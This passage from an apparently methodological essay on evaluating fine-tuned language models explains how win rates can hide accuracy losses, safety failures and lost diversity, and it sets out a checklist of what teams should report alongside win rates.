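| After SFT and DPO | 83.0% | 1.1% |

These results can be converted to win rates by counting a problem as a win for a model if only that model solves it, and as half a win for each model if both or neither do. The win rate is then 50% plus half the difference in accuracy. Against the original model, the DPO model would win 80.3% on GSM8K and 49.1% on AIME. The AIME win rate is close to a draw, even though the DPO model solves less than half as many AIME problems as the original. Against the SFT model, its AIME win rate would be 50.2%, which would hide the loss completely because the loss happened during SFT and DPO recovered a little of it.

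The AIME result is weak evidence that alignment harms mathematics in general, because it is based on only 30 problems and Qwen2.5-14B did slightly better on them after DPO than before any fine-tuning. The arithmetic still applies to any task that both models usually fail, because most comparisons on it are ties.

Diversity can disappear in a similar way. In the example with two possible outputs, best-of-10 gives the good one 99.9% of the time. Its win rate against the starting model is 75%, with ties counted as half, but a user who asked for ten different suggestions would almost always get the same one ten times. Evaluators can detect this by generating several answers to each prompt and measuring how much they differ.

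Jindal and colleagues report accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU and other tests alongside their win rates to catch losses that win rates could hide. On these tests, the model they trained on one of their two preference datasets matched or beat the starting model.

An average of absolute scores can hide a loss too. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO and SimPO using the same starting model and data. DPO averages 63.4 over 11 tests and SimPO averages 62.4, but SimPO scores higher on four of them. DPO's 7.7-point lead on a single test accounts for most of the difference in averages. Without that test, DPO's average lead is 0.3 points. Readers need the score on each test as well as the average.

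### A complete results table

Suppose a team applies two methods, A and B, to the same starting model. The judge compares answers to 1,000 prompts in both orders, and ties count as half a win. The team also gives all three models 1,000 questions with an answer key. People also check each model's answers to the 1,000 prompts for serious failures, which the team defined in advance. The table gives 95% intervals.

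| Result | Starting model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, ties, losses against the starting model | – | 640, 80, 280 | 560, 100, 340 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 50% | 68.0% ± 2.8 | 61.0% ± 2.9 |
| Wins, ties, losses against the other method | – | 430, 160, 410 | 410, 160, 430 |
| Win rate against the other method | – | 51.0% ± 2.8 | 49.0% ± 2.8 |
| Correct answers | 71.0% ± 2.8 | 66.0% ± 2.9 | 72.0% ± 2.8 |
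| Serious failures | 1.0% (0.5 to 1.8) | 3.1% (2.2 to 4.4) | 0.9% (0.5 to 1.7) |
| Median answer length | 210 words | 340 words | 220 words |

If the team published only the win rates against the starting model, Method A would look 7 points better, a gap too large for the choice of prompts to explain, and most readers would choose it.

Most people who saw the whole table would choose B. The judge's direct comparisons of A and B show no clear winner. A answers fewer questions correctly than the starting model did, and its rate of serious failures is about three times B's. A product that gives 100,000 similar answers a day would have roughly 3,100 serious failures with A and 900 with B. A's answers are also more than 50% longer than B's, which may explain some of A's wins.

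When A has more failures than B, readers need the starting model's column to tell whether A introduced the extra failures or B removed them.

Someone building a brainstorming tool might still prefer A if the extra detail is useful and a person checks every answer. The intervals also account only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between training runs. If A came from an unlucky run, another run might have fewer failures.

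### The reporting list

The last column of this table marks the minimum that teams with small budgets should report. "State it" means the team should say what it did, even if it did very little.

| What to report | Why readers need it | Minimum set |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline's exact version and its own absolute scores | Beating a poor model and beating a good one are different achievements | Yes |
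| The judge's exact version, settings and full prompt | An update or a change of wording can alter the verdicts | Yes |
| The order of the answers, and what happened when swapping them changed the verdict | Judges often favour one position | Yes |
| Wins, ties and losses as separate counts | Readers can then apply whichever rule for ties they prefer | Yes |
| The number of missing verdicts for each pair of models | The missing comparisons may differ from the rest | Yes |
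| The source, size and selection of the prompt set, and any overlap with training data | A method may do well only on prompts like those it trained on | Yes |
| Intervals, and which sources of error they cover | A small gap may be noise | Yes |
| Answer lengths and decoding settings | Both can change the result without any better training | Yes |
| The number of training runs and how much their results varied | One run may have been lucky | State it |
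| The number of settings tried for each method, and how the team chose among them | A well-tuned method can beat a neglected one | State it |
| A direct comparison between the leading methods | Results against a shared baseline can put them in the wrong order | If affordable |
| A curve of win rate against KL | One setting may flatter a method or do it an injustice | If affordable |
| All prompts, answers and verdicts | Other people can repeat the judging or look for failures the team missed | Yes, where privacy and safety allow |

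Some of these details also help a team catch its own mistakes. While preparing *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand found that the service relaying his requests had stored the judges' replies and was reusing them. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgements were exact copies, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. He detected the copying because he had logged an identifier for every reply. Also, when the token limit was too low, judges that reason at length before answering returned empty replies, which removed a judge from the panel without any visible error.

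For training runs, the number matters as much as the spread. *Understanding Negative Learning* plots averages over three runs with error bars of one standard deviation. Those bars are not 95% intervals. With three runs, the interval around the average is

± 4.30 × (standard deviation) / √3

or about 2.5 standard deviations on each side. If the win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a 2-point gain over a fixed target is still uncertain after three runs.

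### Small budgets and untrusted metrics

Most of the minimum set consists of facts that the team already has and only needs to write down. A direct comparison takes one more round of judging on existing answers. Most of the compute goes to repeated training and wide searches over settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, and few university groups could run a study that large. But one run in that study took 3 to 6 hours on eight GPUs, or 1 to 2 GPU-days, so repeating the final setting twice for two methods would add 4 to 8 GPU-days. A team without the compute for these repeats can still publish a single run, as long as it doesn't claim that the method is better in general.

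A deeper objection to reporting absolute metrics is that many tasks have none that anyone trusts. Nobody has a reliable score for the quality of a poem, and a bad metric may mislead readers more than none. A win rate therefore makes sense as the main measure for poems, but the lack of a quality score is a weak reason to report it alone. Evaluators can still check whether a poem has the requested number of lines or copies an existing one, and whether the same model still answers factual questions correctly. They can also publish a random sample of the baseline's poems, which would show readers more about its quality than an average score of 7 out of 10.

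### Which measure suits which question

A team choosing between two versions of a model should compare them directly on prompts like those users will send, because the choice depends on their relative quality. Absolute metrics then serve as checks. For example, the team could decide in advance to reject any version that gives more dangerous answers than the current one, whatever its win rate.

Deciding whether a model is good enough to deploy requires absolute standards, since the better of two versions may still be unsafe. Suppose a hospital will accept at most one dangerous answer in 1,000. If evaluators check n independent answers and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

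3 / n

The hospital would therefore need about 3,000 answers with no dangerous ones, or about 4,700 with one, to support the same claim. The prompts must resemble those its staff will write, and the people checking the answers must be able to recognise a dangerous one. A win rate against the hospital's current system can help it decide whether the change is worth making, but only after the model has met the standard.

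Tracking progress over years requires a fixed scale. Suppose each year's model wins 60% of comparisons with the previous year's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, five such steps imply odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the newest model should beat the oldest 88% of the time. If the judge preferred longer answers and each model wrote more than the last, the same win rates could appear without any improvement in content.

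Accuracy on an unchanged set of questions avoids this problem until models answer nearly all of them correctly or the questions leak into training data. When evaluators replace a test, they should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, so that readers can connect the two sets of scores. For open-ended writing, they can keep each year's answers and have one judge compare them all again, because a change of judge could be mistaken for progress.
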